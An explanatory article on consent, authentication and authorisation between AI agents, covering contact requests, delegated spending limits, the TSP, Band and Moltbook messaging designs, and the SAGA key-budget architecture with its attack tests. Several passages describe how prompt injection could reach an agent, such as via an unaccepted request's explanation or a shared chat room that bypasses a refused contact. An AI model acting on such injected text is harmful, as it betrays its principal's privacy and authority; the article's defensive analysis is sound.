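# Consent between AI agents: contact requests, private content and delegated authority

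## What is being consented to, and by whom?

Consent between AI agents means the permissions that people and organisations give, directly or through rules they have set, when software acting for one of them deals with software acting for another. An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that chooses and takes actions towards a goal someone else has set. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), defines agents by their ability to act on decisions that the model makes while it runs, which excludes chatbots that only produce text. Agents can search a calendar, send mail, pay for a service and exchange messages with other agents.

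The person or organisation an agent works for is its principal. The agent, person or service on the other side of an exchange is the counterparty. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the technical mechanisms, also count agents and services as principals, as writers on computer security often do. The narrower sense suits questions of consent better, because an agent has no consent of its own to give. Agents have no legal personhood, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026), and any standing they have comes from a human or organisational principal. When an agent agrees to a request, it is therefore either applying somebody's decision or going beyond what was decided.

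### A meeting, a calendar and a room

Alice wants to meet Bob, who works for another organisation, and asks her agent to arrange it. Her agent must contact Bob's agent and find an hour that suits both people. Alice's calendar includes a medical appointment in the week they are discussing. After the agents agree on a time, Alice's agent hands the room booking to a third agent, which may spend at most $200 on one room.

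*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists calendar management among the everyday uses of agents that a planned project might test. The project would start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. To Alice, Bob's agent may be one of those external agents.

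It also matters whom the agent serves. Economists call it a principal–agent problem when the party doing a job has different motives from the party who ordered it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their own users, but expect the problem to take a different form once agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives are unknown. Bob's agent may obey Bob perfectly and still press for details that Alice would rather keep to herself.

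### Who is asking, and what may it do?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation settles what that party may do. One NIST definition of authorisation is a right or permission to access a system resource. South says a service has to answer this question: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time? Authentication answers only part of it, by identifying the agent and the entity. The service has to recognise the agent's software and, separately, Alice, and it needs some record that she meant to delegate these particular powers.

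Current practice often fails the first of these checks. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that give anyone who presents them access to a service. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that followed the concept paper, Fisher and his colleague Ryan Galluzzo describe people handing their own login details to their agents. If Alice does this, the booking service cannot tell her from her agent, and its records will show that Alice booked the room herself.

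Systems answer both questions largely with digital signatures, tokens and scopes. A digital signature is the result of a cryptographic operation on data that lets a recipient check where the data came from and whether anyone has altered them. Under the definition in NIST's *digital signature* entry, it also stops the signer from credibly denying the signature. A token is a digital credential that a service checks before allowing a request. A scope is the set of operations and resources that a token or other permission covers. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the web standard behind many such tokens, gives the example of a printing service that fetches a customer's photos with a token she has approved, without learning her password.

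None of these devices determines what an agent ought to do. A valid signature on a message from Bob's agent shows where the message came from, but Alice's agent is still free to ignore the message. A verified identity also doesn't predict conduct very well, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential verifying an agent's identity therefore cannot guarantee its behavior.

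### Permission to make contact, to disclose and to act

Alice's errand needs three kinds of permission: for her agent to contact Bob's, for private content such as her free hours to pass between them, and for an agent to act, either by entering a meeting in a calendar or by spending money in Alice's name.

Having one of these permissions does not give an agent another. Zhou and Zhang argue that a workflow needs a new decision at every trust boundary, meaning every point where data or control passes to a party with its own identity and interests. Their example is an assistant that compiles a report from approved records. To read a record, the assistant needs access to its source. To send the record to an outside processing service, it needs permission to disclose the record to that service. To have a second agent review the draft, it needs authority to share the draft. Delivery must meet whatever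 conditions the user set on the content, the recipient and prior approval.

When the agents arrange the meeting, Bob's agent agrees only to receive messages by accepting contact. Acceptance does not entitle it to know why Alice is busy on Tuesday, or allow Alice's agent to write into Bob's calendar. SAGA, one of the security architectures in Zhou and Zhang's survey, separates permission to establish contact from authorisation of the requests that follow. Permission to read information is also separate from permission to share it. Alice's agent must read the medical appointment to avoid double-booking her, but it only needs to tell Bob's agent that she is busy. Contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, gives one account of why the clinic may know the reason and Bob may not. The third agent may spend Alice's money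 but does not need to see her calendar.

One permission does not imply another of the same kind either. Permission to book a room does not allow an agent to order lunch for ten. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which sets out conditions for valid delegation by the holder of an online account, would have users authorise one task without authorising another, so that permission for one workflow cannot become "a general license to act inside the account". It also limits every authorisation to the rights the user already has.

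Permission can come from a grant or an approval. A grant is the authority a principal gives an agent for a task, together with its conditions. An approval is a person's explicit yes to one sensitive operation, or to a wider grant. "One room, at most $200" is a grant, and the third agent does not need to ask anyone while it stays within those terms. If the only available room costs $240, the third agent needs an approval. Alice's agent cannot give it, because Alice only gave that agent authority to pass on spending of up to $200, so Alice has to approve the higher price herself.

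An agent's permissions are easily confused with its abilities. Agents work through tools, which are functions they can call to send a message, search a database or make a payment. Zhou and Zhang distinguish tool availability, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which determines what it is allowed to do. The booking tool in Alice's case may well accept five rooms as readily as one, and charge a card whose own limit is several thousand dollars. Unless some component between the agent and the booking service checks the number of rooms and the price, the $200 limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

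### Whose consent each step needs

For the meeting, the permissions divide up roughly as follows.

| Step | Who has to agree | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent reads her calendar | Alice | Reading entries in order to find free hours |
| Alice's agent writes to Bob's agent | Alice, and Bob (in person or through rules he has set) | Messages about a meeting |
| The agents compare free hours | Alice and Bob, each for their own calendar; people named in an entry, if details about them would go out | Free and busy times, without reasons |
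| The meeting goes into both calendars | Alice and Bob | One entry at the agreed time |
| The third agent takes over the booking | Alice | One room, at most $200, and the details needed to book it |
| The booking service accepts the request | The booking service, on its own terms; Alice's grant must still cover the purchase | One reservation and one payment |

Consent is harder to settle for the people named in the calendar. Alice's entry may name her doctor, and other entries will name colleagues and friends, none of whom has ever dealt with Bob or with either agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts tried to foresee problems of this sort. The participants raised both group consent, for agents that serve several people at once, and the effects of an agent's actions on bystanders,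 but left open whose consent governs those effects. The article reports expert opinion rather than measurements. In Alice's case, the agent can send only free and busy times, which disclose nothing about the doctor and so leave little that would need the doctor's consent.

The booking service has a different claim to be on the list, because it runs the servers, holds the rooms and decides what kinds of customer it will deal with. Alice's permission to her agent does not by itself oblige the service to accept an agent as a customer.

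### Why agents make access control harder

Access control, which means deciding who may do what with which resource and enforcing that decision, is much older than language models. Older cases like the photo-printing service are easier because programmers decided in advance which requests the service would make, so the customer can be told what they are. According to Zhou and Zhang, this is what changes with agents. In conventional systems the sequence of calls is written in the code, separate from any untrusted data, whereas an agent assembles its sequence as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has come across.

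When the principal gives permission, the agent's plan does not yet exist. Agents find tools and other agents at run time, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that rules which assume a fixed set of states are impractical for them. The instructions are also vague. South contrasts the click of a button, a clear and auditable sign of what a user wants, with a forwarded email thread and a line asking the agent to deal with it. In the second case the agent has to work out how much authority it has received. This uncertainty makes it hard to apply the principle of least privilege, the security rule that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable.

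Zhou and Zhang add that the permissions a job requires depend on the plan. Alice's agent could compare free hours itself, message by message, or it could upload her whole calendar to an online scheduling service. The second plan cannot work without the upload, so a check that asks only whether each permission is necessary to the plan will pass it, although Alice's errand never needed the disclosure. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look for

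π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach goal g at an acceptable quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is what the current grant allows. In words: among the plans that are good enough, find one that fits inside the permission already given. If there is none, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. The condition is simple to state. Applying it is less simple, since an agent may have to look at some resources before it knows which plans there are, and even looking requires permission.

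Text can also influence an agent without having any authority over it. Suppose Alice has allowed her agent to send the agenda to Bob. The agent can take his address from a staff directory, because the address only settles a detail of what Alice has already allowed. Bob's agent then asks it to copy the agenda to Bob's assistant. The request is relevant and may be innocent, but nobody on Alice's side has agreed to a new recipient. The directory entry and the request both reach the language model as text in the same context. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read, but the problem can arise without malice. Restricting the form of a message does not solve it. Zhou and Zhang imagine a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is cleared for release. The answer carries almost no information but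 can still cause confidential data to be released, so what matters is whether the source had the authority to clear the draft. A principal can grant some authority of this kind in advance. For instance, Alice might let Bob's agent pick any hour from a list.

Work can also outlast the conditions under which someone approved it. Alice falls ill and cancels the meeting, but the third agent already has its instructions and keeps looking for a room. Zhou and Zhang describe stored copies of data that remain after access to the source is lost, and retries that repeat an operation whose first attempt may have succeeded. Tokens do not track these changes by themselves, so the third agent's token may still be valid after Alice cancels. South describes the opposite problem, where a long task outlasts its first token and the system has to renew access without giving the agent more than it needs.

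Jenkins and colleagues attribute the problem to treating consent as a single event, in which the user agrees, the service acts, and the process ends. In their counterexample, an agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to a restaurant. The reservation falls through and the agent moves on to another restaurant, which the user might have preferred in the first place, but the first restaurant already has the address.

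## How does one agent ask another to accept contact?

Alice's agent cannot compare free hours with Bob's agent until Bob's agent agrees to accept its messages. Alice's agent asks for this by sending a contact request. If Bob's side accepts, the agents have a relationship, a recorded state in which one or both accept the other's messages.

Programmers had conventions for requests between software agents long before language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, made its Request Interaction Protocol a standard in December 2002. Under the protocol, one agent, the Initiator, sends another, the Participant, a *request* to perform some action, and the Participant replies with *refuse* or *agree* (FIPA, 2002). It may skip *agree* if it can finish the action before the deadline in the request. After agreeing, it has to report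 *failure*, *inform-done* if it succeeded, or *inform-result* if it also has a result to send. The Initiator gives the conversation a unique identifier, which both agents attach to every message so that they can tell one exchange from another.

Either agent can answer any message with *not-understood*, which may end the exchange and void anything agreed in it. The Initiator can also send *cancel* at any point, and the Participant then reports either that it has stopped or that the cancellation failed. FIPA deliberately left harder cases open, including the effects of cancelling an action and problems caused by asynchronous messages.

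A contact request would fit into this protocol as a request for one more action, "accept my messages from now on". But FIPA's Participant already does what a contact request asks for. It reads whatever the Initiator sends, and sends a refusal if it does not want to comply. An agent that anyone on the internet can reach may not want to read everything it is sent or to send refusals.

### The states of a request

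Later designs track the request itself. On Band (also known as Thenvoi), a platform where agents of different owners work together, a request stays pending until the recipient approves or rejects it or it expires. According to Band's *Contacts & Discovery*, either party can later revoke an approved contact. Adding FIPA's option to cancel gives five states. The table combines several designs, and none of the systems below follows it exactly.

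| State | What the requester may do | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Wait, or withdraw the request | Accept, refuse, or leave the request unanswered |
| Accepted | Send messages, or end the relationship | Send messages, or end the relationship |
| Refused | Ask again only if the recipient's rules allow it | Send a request of its own after a change of mind |
| Expired | Send a new request | Nothing, since a late acceptance has no effect |
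| Cancelled (the requester withdrew, or either party ended the relationship) | Send a new request | Treat further messages as a stranger's |

A request can expire without anyone deciding on it, so Alice's agent has better grounds for asking again after an expiry than after a refusal. The request and the permission it asks for can have separate time limits. RCAN's *Consent Wire Protocol*, a message format for consent between robots, has one field for when the request expires and another for how long the permission should last, from about a minute to a year. Alice could give Bob a week to answer a request for one day's contact.

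### Alice's request in the Trust Spanning Protocol

Band can record these states centrally because both agents use its platform. The Trust Spanning Protocol (TSP) is for parties that may not share a platform. Trust over IP, a project hosted by the Linux Foundation, designed it as a general layer for secure messages, and AI agents are only one of its intended uses. Wenjing Chu, one of its two authors, recommends it as a trust layer for agent protocols. *TSP* (Chu, 2025), a set of slides from November, also announced a second revision of the specification. The revision changes the messages that form relationships, but the slides give no new names for them. The names below come from the previous draft, so developers should check them against the current text.

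Under Trust over IP's *Trust Spanning Protocol (TSP) Specification*, each agent has one or more verifiable identifiers, each with its own cryptographic keys for signing and encrypting messages. Each agent also keeps a table of relationships, and each entry pairs one of its identifiers with another party's.

Alice's agent needs Bob's identifier, which it has to get outside the protocol, for example from Bob's email signature. Trust over IP's *TSP-Enabled AI Agent Protocols*, an unfinished draft that applies TSP to AI agents, would require every agent to have a public "Introduction VID", an identifier that strangers can use for first contact. The agent may keep its other identifiers private. Alice's agent looks up Bob's identifier, obtains his public keys and a delivery address, and verifies them. It can then record a one-way relationship with Bob's agent in its own table, although nobody on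 Bob's side has heard from Alice yet.

Alice's agent then sends a message called NEW_REL. The envelope carries both identifiers. The payload, which the agent should encrypt, marks the message as a request for a relationship and includes a nonce, a one-time value that stops an attacker from replaying a recorded request. A signature covers the whole message. NEW_REL has no field for an expiry date or a reason, so Bob's agent learns which identifier the request came from but not that it concerns a meeting. RCAN's format does require a justification. TSP permits Alice's agent to add an explanation as ordinary data in the same message. The explanation would then reach Bob's agent before anyone on Bob's side had agreed to read anything from Alice, and a hostile sender could put a prompt injection there instead.

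Bob's agent looks up Alice's identifier and verifies it in turn. If the check fails, the agent should drop the message without replying and may block that identifier for a while. If the check succeeds, it shows that the holder of the identifier's keys sent the request, but not whether that holder is the Alice whom Bob met at a conference. Trust over IP concedes that TSP "cannot instantiate trust where none exists".

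If Bob's side agrees, his agent answers with NEW_REL_REPLY. The reply contains a thread identifier, a short fingerprint computed from the request, which ties the reply to that specific request. Both agents store the identifier and use it in later messages. Each agent's table now has a two-way entry for the other, and the two can start discussing the meeting.

OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Getting started*, a guide to software that implements TSP, goes through the same sequence with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice's program sends the request and waits. Bob's program prints the request with its thread identifier, and the relationship becomes two-way after Bob types a separate command to accept it. The example shows that the sequence runs, but not that it works among many strangers. OpenWallet Foundation's *Trust Spanning Protocol* page describes the software as an early implementation of a draft.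 The demonstration server restarts at least once a week and may lose its identifiers each time.

In another of the guide's examples, Alice's message reaches Bob before he has accepted her. Both users verify each other's identifiers, and Alice sends "Hello Bob!" without first asking for a relationship. Bob's program displays a relationship request and then the greeting, although he has not typed the command to accept. This happens because TSP relationships run in one direction by default, so an agent that has verified a sender's identifier can receive from that sender without agreeing to anything in return. The table of states implies that Alice's messages are held back until Bob accepts, but a developer who wants that behavior would have to add the rule.

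If Alice no longer needs the contact after the meeting, her agent sends REL_CANCEL with the thread identifier. If Bob's agent has a two-way relationship on record, it replies with its own REL_CANCEL and deletes the entry. If it has only a one-way relationship with Alice's agent as the sender, it deletes the entry without replying. If it has no such relationship on record, it ignores the message. The two messages may cross if both sides cancel at once. Trust over IP does not consider an explicit cancellation strictly necessary, but an application may need one if it has to know when a relationship ended.

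A third party can also make the introduction. If Carol's agent has relationships with both Alice's and Bob's agents, it can send Alice's agent a referral, called 3P_REFER_REL, containing Bob's identifier. Alice's agent then sends NEW_REL to Bob's agent as usual, and Bob's side decides whether to accept. However, Carol's agent has already shared Bob's identifier by the time Alice's request gives his side its first chance to object.

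Trust over IP suggests building groups through referrals, where one member who knows everybody introduces the others to each other. The number of requests rises quickly as the group grows. If that member knows nine people who do not know one another, those nine form 36 pairs, and each pair needs its own request and answer.

### Silence or a refusal

Bob's agent can decline Alice's request in two ways. It can send REL_CANCEL with a code that gives some indication of why, or it can send nothing. Trust over IP calls silence the more private option. Alice's side learns from any reply that the identifier is in use and that software behind it has processed her request, and it learns more from a reason code. A spammer who tries many identifiers to find out which are live would find a refusal nearly as useful as an acceptance. People who can observe the network also learn something from a reply,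 because the identifiers on the envelope are visible even when the content is encrypted.

For Alice, silence is hard to interpret. Her request may have been lost, or Bob's agent may be offline. Bob may have refused, or he may not have looked at the request yet. The check on her identifier may have failed because of a mistake in her setup. Bob's agent may even be willing to receive her messages but not want to reply, since Trust over IP allows silence in that case too. Depending on the reason, Alice's agent should resend the request, fix its identifier, give up, wait, or send its message about the meeting. If it guesses wrong and keeps resending, Bob's agent may block it, and if it waits, the week of the meeting may pass. This uncertainty mostly hurts honest requesters, because a spammer does not much care about any single answer.

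An expiry date on the request would let Alice's agent know when to stop waiting without requiring Bob's agent to reveal anything. RCAN's requests have such a date, but NEW_REL's do not. Trust over IP's draft for AI agents addresses the problem with an exchange in which one agent sends *Propose*, the other answers *Accept*, and the first confirms with *Ack*. Both *Propose* and *Accept* must carry a time limit, under a general rule that no message may leave its sender exposed indefinitely while the other side decides. Only the *Ack* binds the parties. If the sender of an *Accept* tries to withdraw it while a valid *Ack* is on its way, the *Ack* prevails.

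If contact requests worked like this, Alice could call off the meeting after Bob's agent had accepted, as long as her own agent had not yet sent its *Ack*, and no relationship would form. However, Trust over IP wrote the pattern for negotiations between agents whose identifiers TSP has already authenticated, not to replace NEW_REL. Its editors still want the working group to confirm the rules on time limits and binding.

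The case for silence is also weaker when the requester is not a stranger. If Carol referred Alice, then Alice already knows that Bob's identifier is probably live, so she learns little from an explicit refusal. Bob's agent could reasonably stay silent towards unknown identifiers but send refusals to people one of his contacts has introduced.

### Who gives the answer?

"Bob's side agrees" can mean that Bob read the request and said yes, that a program applied a rule, or that the language model behind his agent decided. TSP leaves the choice among these to the application, but Moltbook and Band have had to make it.

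Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Five days after its founder began building it, the site claimed 1.5 million agents as users, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. To message another agent privately, an agent must first send a request, addressed to either the other agent's name or its owner's handle on X. The other agent's owner must approve the request before the two can exchange messages, according to MCPBundles' *Moltbook Dm Send Request*, a listing in a catalogue of tools that agents can call.

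The catalogue's entry for the approving tool is weaker. There MCPBundles writes that the owner "should typically decide", but the agent itself calls the tool. The Moltbook CLI's *Module dm*, part of a command-line program for using the site, likewise puts the functions for approving and rejecting requests next to those for reading and sending messages. MCPBundles also recommends that the agent check for requests during its "heartbeat", a routine that it runs at intervals. An agent could therefore find a request, approve it and start a conversation while its owner is asleep. After that, the main way to bring in a person is a marker on individual messages that the other agent's owner has to answer. As MCPBundles describes it, the agent that sends the message sets this marker, so Alice's agent would flag a message for Bob's attention.

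These descriptions come from software that connects to Moltbook, not from Moltbook's own rules. Moltbook's servers might check for the owner's approval in a way the tools do not mention, and neither the catalogue nor the command-line program shows that the feature is still running. If the tools work as described, the owner's right to decide is only an instruction to the agent, like an unchecked $200 limit.

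A developer whose agent connects through Band's software kit can choose one of three settings for handling contact requests. With DISABLED, the agent ignores the requests and its owner answers them in Band's interface. With CALLBACK, the kit runs a function the developer wrote, which might accept anyone from two named companies and reject everyone else. With HUB_ROOM, the kit posts the request as a message in a dedicated room, where the agent's language model reads it and reasons about whether to accept.

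DISABLED gives Bob the most control, but he may be slow to answer, and people who receive too many such questions tend to stop reading them. A callback is fast and predictable. It applies a decision that Bob, or the developer on his behalf, made earlier, much like the contact policies in the SAGA architecture, but it will handle unforeseen cases badly. The model may handle unusual requests better, but it has to read a request to judge it, so a stranger's text reaches the model before anyone has accepted contact. When the model decides, Bob has consented to its judgement, which is quite different from consenting to contact from Alice.

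All three settings lead to the same approved state, so Alice's agent cannot tell from the approval whether Bob himself was involved. RCAN's format gives the requester some evidence of the owner's involvement. When one robot asks another for access, the second robot notifies its owner, who approves in an app. The message granting consent must be signed with the owner's credential, and any grant without that signature must be rejected. The owner may also allow less than the requester wanted. These requests can include permission to control a robot as well as contact, which may justify the extra steps. But the signature proves only that the owner's credential was used. If Bob stored his credential where his agent could use it unattended, the agent could sign for him.

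Trust over IP doubts that people can stay involved at all, arguing that where agents number in the hundreds of thousands or millions, they make trust decisions too often for any system that relies on human authorisation. That fairly describes Moltbook, if its figures are right, but Bob may get only a handful of requests a week from outside his organisation and could answer each one himself. A rule for the people he expects to hear from, with everyone else referred to him, would meet most of his needs.

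### Strangers in a shared room

Band requires a contact request only between agents of different organisations. Agents with the same owner can see each other without one, and anyone who joins an organisation automatically becomes a contact of all its other members. Each agent's handle begins with its owner's name, so a request from @alice/scheduler at least shows whose agent is asking.

Contacts govern only who may add participants to a chat room. Once two agents share a room, either can message the other by mentioning it, whether or not they are contacts. Suppose Mallory's agent asks Bob's agent for contact, and Bob, who does not know Mallory, rejects the request. Carol's agent, which has both agents as approved contacts, then opens a room for a joint project and adds them. Mallory's agent can now message Bob's agent directly, even though Bob refused the contact request.

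This can happen without Carol or her agent intending any harm. When Bob approved Carol, he in effect also approved anyone she might bring into a room with him. Mallory therefore only has to persuade one of Bob's contacts, not Bob himself, and those contacts include every colleague in his organisation, whom he never approved individually. Mallory's agent gains only a way to put text in front of Bob's agent, but that is enough to start a prompt injection.

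It is also unclear how far revocation helps. Band promises that either party can revoke a contact at any time and that this cuts off access immediately. But if the rule about rooms has no exceptions, Bob could revoke Carol to stop her from adding his agent to new rooms, and her agent could still message his in the room they already share. Revocation would not affect Mallory's agent, since Bob has no contact with it to revoke.

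Carol's agent could instead have introduced the two through a TSP referral, and Bob's side would then have received a request it could ignore. Without Band's rule, a group of ten would need 36 separate requests, and few people would use a group chat that began that way. A platform could keep most of the rule's convenience by asking Bob once, before his agent enters a room, whether he accepts the participants who are not yet his contacts.

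## How can limits on contact be enforced?

A record that Bob has accepted Alice's agent as a contact does not by itself limit how often that agent writes to his, or stop agents he never accepted from writing. Some component has to check each attempt against Bob's rules, preferably before the language model behind his agent reads any of the message. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptographic keys for this. An agent needs a key to start a conversation with Bob's agent, and the system gives a fixed number of keys to each agent his rules allow and none to the rest.

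SAGA (Security Architecture for Governing Agentic systems) is a research prototype from Northeastern University. Bob writes a contact policy in advance that sets which agents may contact his agent and how often. A central service called the Provider stores the policy and applies it whenever another agent asks to reach Bob's agent, so no request has to wait for Bob's answer.

### Registering a person and an agent

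Bob first registers himself. He gives the Provider a passphrase, an email address that serves as his identifier, and a certificate that ties the address to his public signing key. The Provider verifies his identity through an outside service, which must also certify that he is human. Only a registered person can register agents, so an agent cannot register copies of itself.

Bob then registers his calendar agent, giving the device, network address and port where others can reach it. His software creates long-term keys for the agent and a batch of one-time keys. Each one-time key has a public half, which Bob signs and uploads, and a secret half, which his agent keeps. The Provider checks the signatures, stores the entry and signs it. Bob's agent can show the Provider's signature to other agents to prove that it is registered.

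### Fifteen keys, not twenty-five

Each rule in a contact policy combines a pattern for agent identifiers with a budget, which is the number of one-time keys a matching agent may collect. In an example policy from Syros and colleagues, three rules match Alice's calendar agent.

| Pattern | Agents it matches | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | Alice's calendar agent | 15 |
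| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | Any calendar agent at her company | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | Any agent at her company | 25 |

If Bob adopts this policy, Alice's agent gets 15 keys. The most specific matching rule sets the budget, even when a broader rule would allow more keys, and budgets from different rules are not added together. A colleague's calendar agent therefore gets 10 keys, although the broadest rule would give it 25.

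This lets Bob make exceptions. A budget of −1 blocks an agent, so he can block one agent at Alice's company and still admit the rest. If the most generous rule won, the 25-key rule would cancel the block. An agent that matches no rule gets no key, which keeps out spammers but also anyone Bob didn't think of who has a good reason to write. A very broad rule with a budget of one key would let such people make their case.

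Each key can be exchanged for one access token, and each token allows a limited number of requests. If Bob's agent sets that limit at 20, Alice's agent can use its 15 keys to make at most 15 × 20 = 300 requests, after which the Provider refuses it further keys until Bob changes his policy. It will probably make fewer, because tokens expire and both agents discard a token when they consider the task finished, so unused requests are lost. If arranging a meeting takes six requests, Alice's agent will run out of keys after 15 meetings, having made only 90 requests.

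Budgets protect Bob less well against groups of agents. The Provider keeps a separate count for every pair of agents, so the broadest rule allows 25 keys to each agent at the company, not 25 to the company as a whole. If Bob has uploaded 100 keys, four agents can use them all by taking 25 each. Alice's agent would then get no keys until Bob uploaded more, even if it had used none of its own budget.

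### From a key to a token

To contact Bob's agent, Alice's agent sends a request to the Provider. The Provider finds the rule that applies and checks that Alice's agent has keys left. It then returns the address of Bob's agent with a one-time key and lowers the number of keys left by one. Handing out one key at a time limits what an attacker gains by taking over Alice's agent.

Alice's agent verifies Bob's signatures on what it has received and connects directly to his agent over TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to secure websites. Each agent checks the other's certificate. Alice's agent presents the one-time key and its own registration entry, signed by the Provider.

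The two agents now compute a shared key by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties arrive at the same secret without ever sending it. Let x be the secret half of the long-term key belonging to Alice's agent, and y the secret half of Bob's one-time key. The public halves are gˣ and gʸ, both modulo a large prime p. Alice's agent raises gʸ to the power x, Bob's agent raises gˣ to the power y, and both obtain

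g^(xy) mod p.

Someone who knows only the public halves cannot feasibly compute this number. Both agents derive an encryption key K from it, and Bob's agent creates

token = Enc_K(N, T_issued, T_expire, Q_max, PAC),

where Enc_K means encryption under K, N is a random one-time value, the two T's are the times of issue and expiry, Q_max is the request limit, and PAC is the public long-term key of Alice's agent. Alice's agent attaches the token to every request. Bob's agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, has not expired and has requests left.

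The Provider takes no part in these later messages. It counts keys and Bob's agent counts requests, so the cap of 300 depends on both counting correctly. Blocking Alice's agent at the Provider therefore only stops it from getting new keys. Any token Alice's agent already holds could still allow up to 20 more requests, unless Bob's agent discards it.

Syros and colleagues describe a token as scoped to a specific task. But none of its five fields describes a task, so the scoping relies on the agents discarding the token once the task is done.

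### What the checks cost

A low request limit gives a hijacked agent less room, but it sends agents back to the Provider more often. Syros and colleagues model the total delay for m requests as

c(m) = (RTT + t_crypto) × ⌈m / Q_max⌉,

where RTT is the time for a message to reach the Provider and an answer to return, t_crypto is the time for the cryptography, about 7 milliseconds, and the brackets round up. A hundred requests need a hundred visits to the Provider if each token allows one request, and five visits if it allows 20.

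They tested the design on three tasks, each with two agents working on synthetic data. One pair scheduled a meeting, another compiled an expense report from two mailboxes, and a third wrote a blog post about AI and privacy. All the agents finished their tasks. The timings below assume ten requests per token, with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US West Coast. The last column is calculated from the other three.

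| Task and model | Model time (s) | Network time (s) | SAGA's overhead (s) | SAGA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 0.8 | 0.165 | 0.3% |
| Expense report, GPT-4.1 | 26.9 | 1.3 | 0.165 | 0.6% |
| Blog post, Qwen-2.5 72B | 363.6 | 1.3 | 0.165 | 0.05% |

The paper reports an overhead of under 0.6% for "the fastest calendar task", but according to its own timings that figure is for the expense report. The overhead is a small share of the running time mainly because the models are slow. With a model ten times as fast, the same 0.165 seconds would be about 4% of the expense report's running time. The distances are also simulated, with delays sampled from public network measurements. Even so, a sixth of a second is a short delay for a check that runs once per token. Registration takes the Provider about 0.2 seconds, once for each person and each agent.

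A central service must also handle many users. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a conference talk on a later version, reports a measured capacity of about 270 million agents. That version splits the registry into seven parts and keeps several copies of each, so the service keeps working when individual machines fail.

### What the design stops, and what it takes on trust

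Syros and colleagues built eight attacking agents, and seven of them failed. The receiving agent rejected a caller without a valid certificate, a caller with neither a key nor a token, and a caller whose token had expired or been used up. It also rejected a caller that presented a token issued to another agent, because the long-term key in the token did not match. The Provider refused to give a key to an agent outside the contact policy. Two other agents failed when one tried to use another agent's registration signature and the other tried to register copies of itself.

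The eighth attacker held a valid token, so it got through and could send messages until the token expired. The later slides list this among eight attacks "successfully mitigated", which is accurate only if mitigation includes limiting the damage. Similarly, a thief who copies both a token and the private keys of the agent it belongs to can do whatever that agent could do, within the same limits.

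The attacks came from the designers' own list, so they show that the software performs its checks but don't show that the list is complete. In the later version, Syros and colleagues add stronger evidence by using two automated verification tools to prove that the protocol authenticates agents and keeps their messages secret, even against an attacker who can intercept and forge traffic but cannot break the cryptography.

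Those guarantees assume that the identity service can recognise real people and that nobody steals their login details. Checking that someone is human also doesn't establish that they are registering for the first time, so a person with two email addresses might pass the check twice and collect two budgets, unless the identity service notices. An attacker may also trick Bob into adding a rule.

Every agent also needs a public network address where others can reach it directly. SAGA is designed for agents on personal devices, but phones and home computers usually share an address with other devices behind a router. Finally, SAGA relies on the network to handle floods of traffic. An unlisted agent that knows the address of Bob's agent can still send it any number of requests, and Bob's agent has to refuse each one.

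### One request can be enough

A token limits who may talk to Bob's agent and how often, but not what they say or what Bob's agent tells them. In the expense-report test, one agent asked another to search its owner's mailbox for the costs of a trip. The reply to that one request listed a hotel, two meals and a conference fee, and gave the owner's email address. The disclosure was the purpose of that task, but a dishonest agent with a valid token could ask for the same list, and a cap of 300 requests would not help if the first one succeeded.

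Syros and colleagues say that SAGA is not meant to defend against prompt injection, and suggest using it alongside other tools for that. A cap on requests slows an attacker who needs many attempts, and registration makes it possible to trace the attempts to a person. Neither stops Alice's agent from telling Bob about the medical appointment in her calendar.

### What A2A leaves to each deployment

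SAGA is a prototype, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has wide industry backing. Google published A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could find one another and exchange tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. In the month A2A was released, Syros and colleagues objected that it had no central registry, no way to state or enforce a contact policy for each agent, no component to supervise contact between agents, and no protection against hostile agents. A2A has since reached version 1.0.

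Under that version, an agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed location on its web domain. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, version, skills and technical capabilities, the formats it handles and the interfaces where it takes requests. Security requirements and signatures are optional. Bob could use his card to announce that his agent schedules meetings and that callers need a token from his employer's login service. The card has no standard field for a list of permitted callers or a budget.

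The server that runs Bob's agent must authenticate every incoming request in the way its card declares. ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol* lists the options, which include API keys, OAuth tokens and mutual TLS, where both sides present certificates. These differ widely in what they reveal about the caller. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the authenticated caller may be a coordinating service acting for an end user. Bob's server might then know that the request came from Alice's company but not that it came from Alice.

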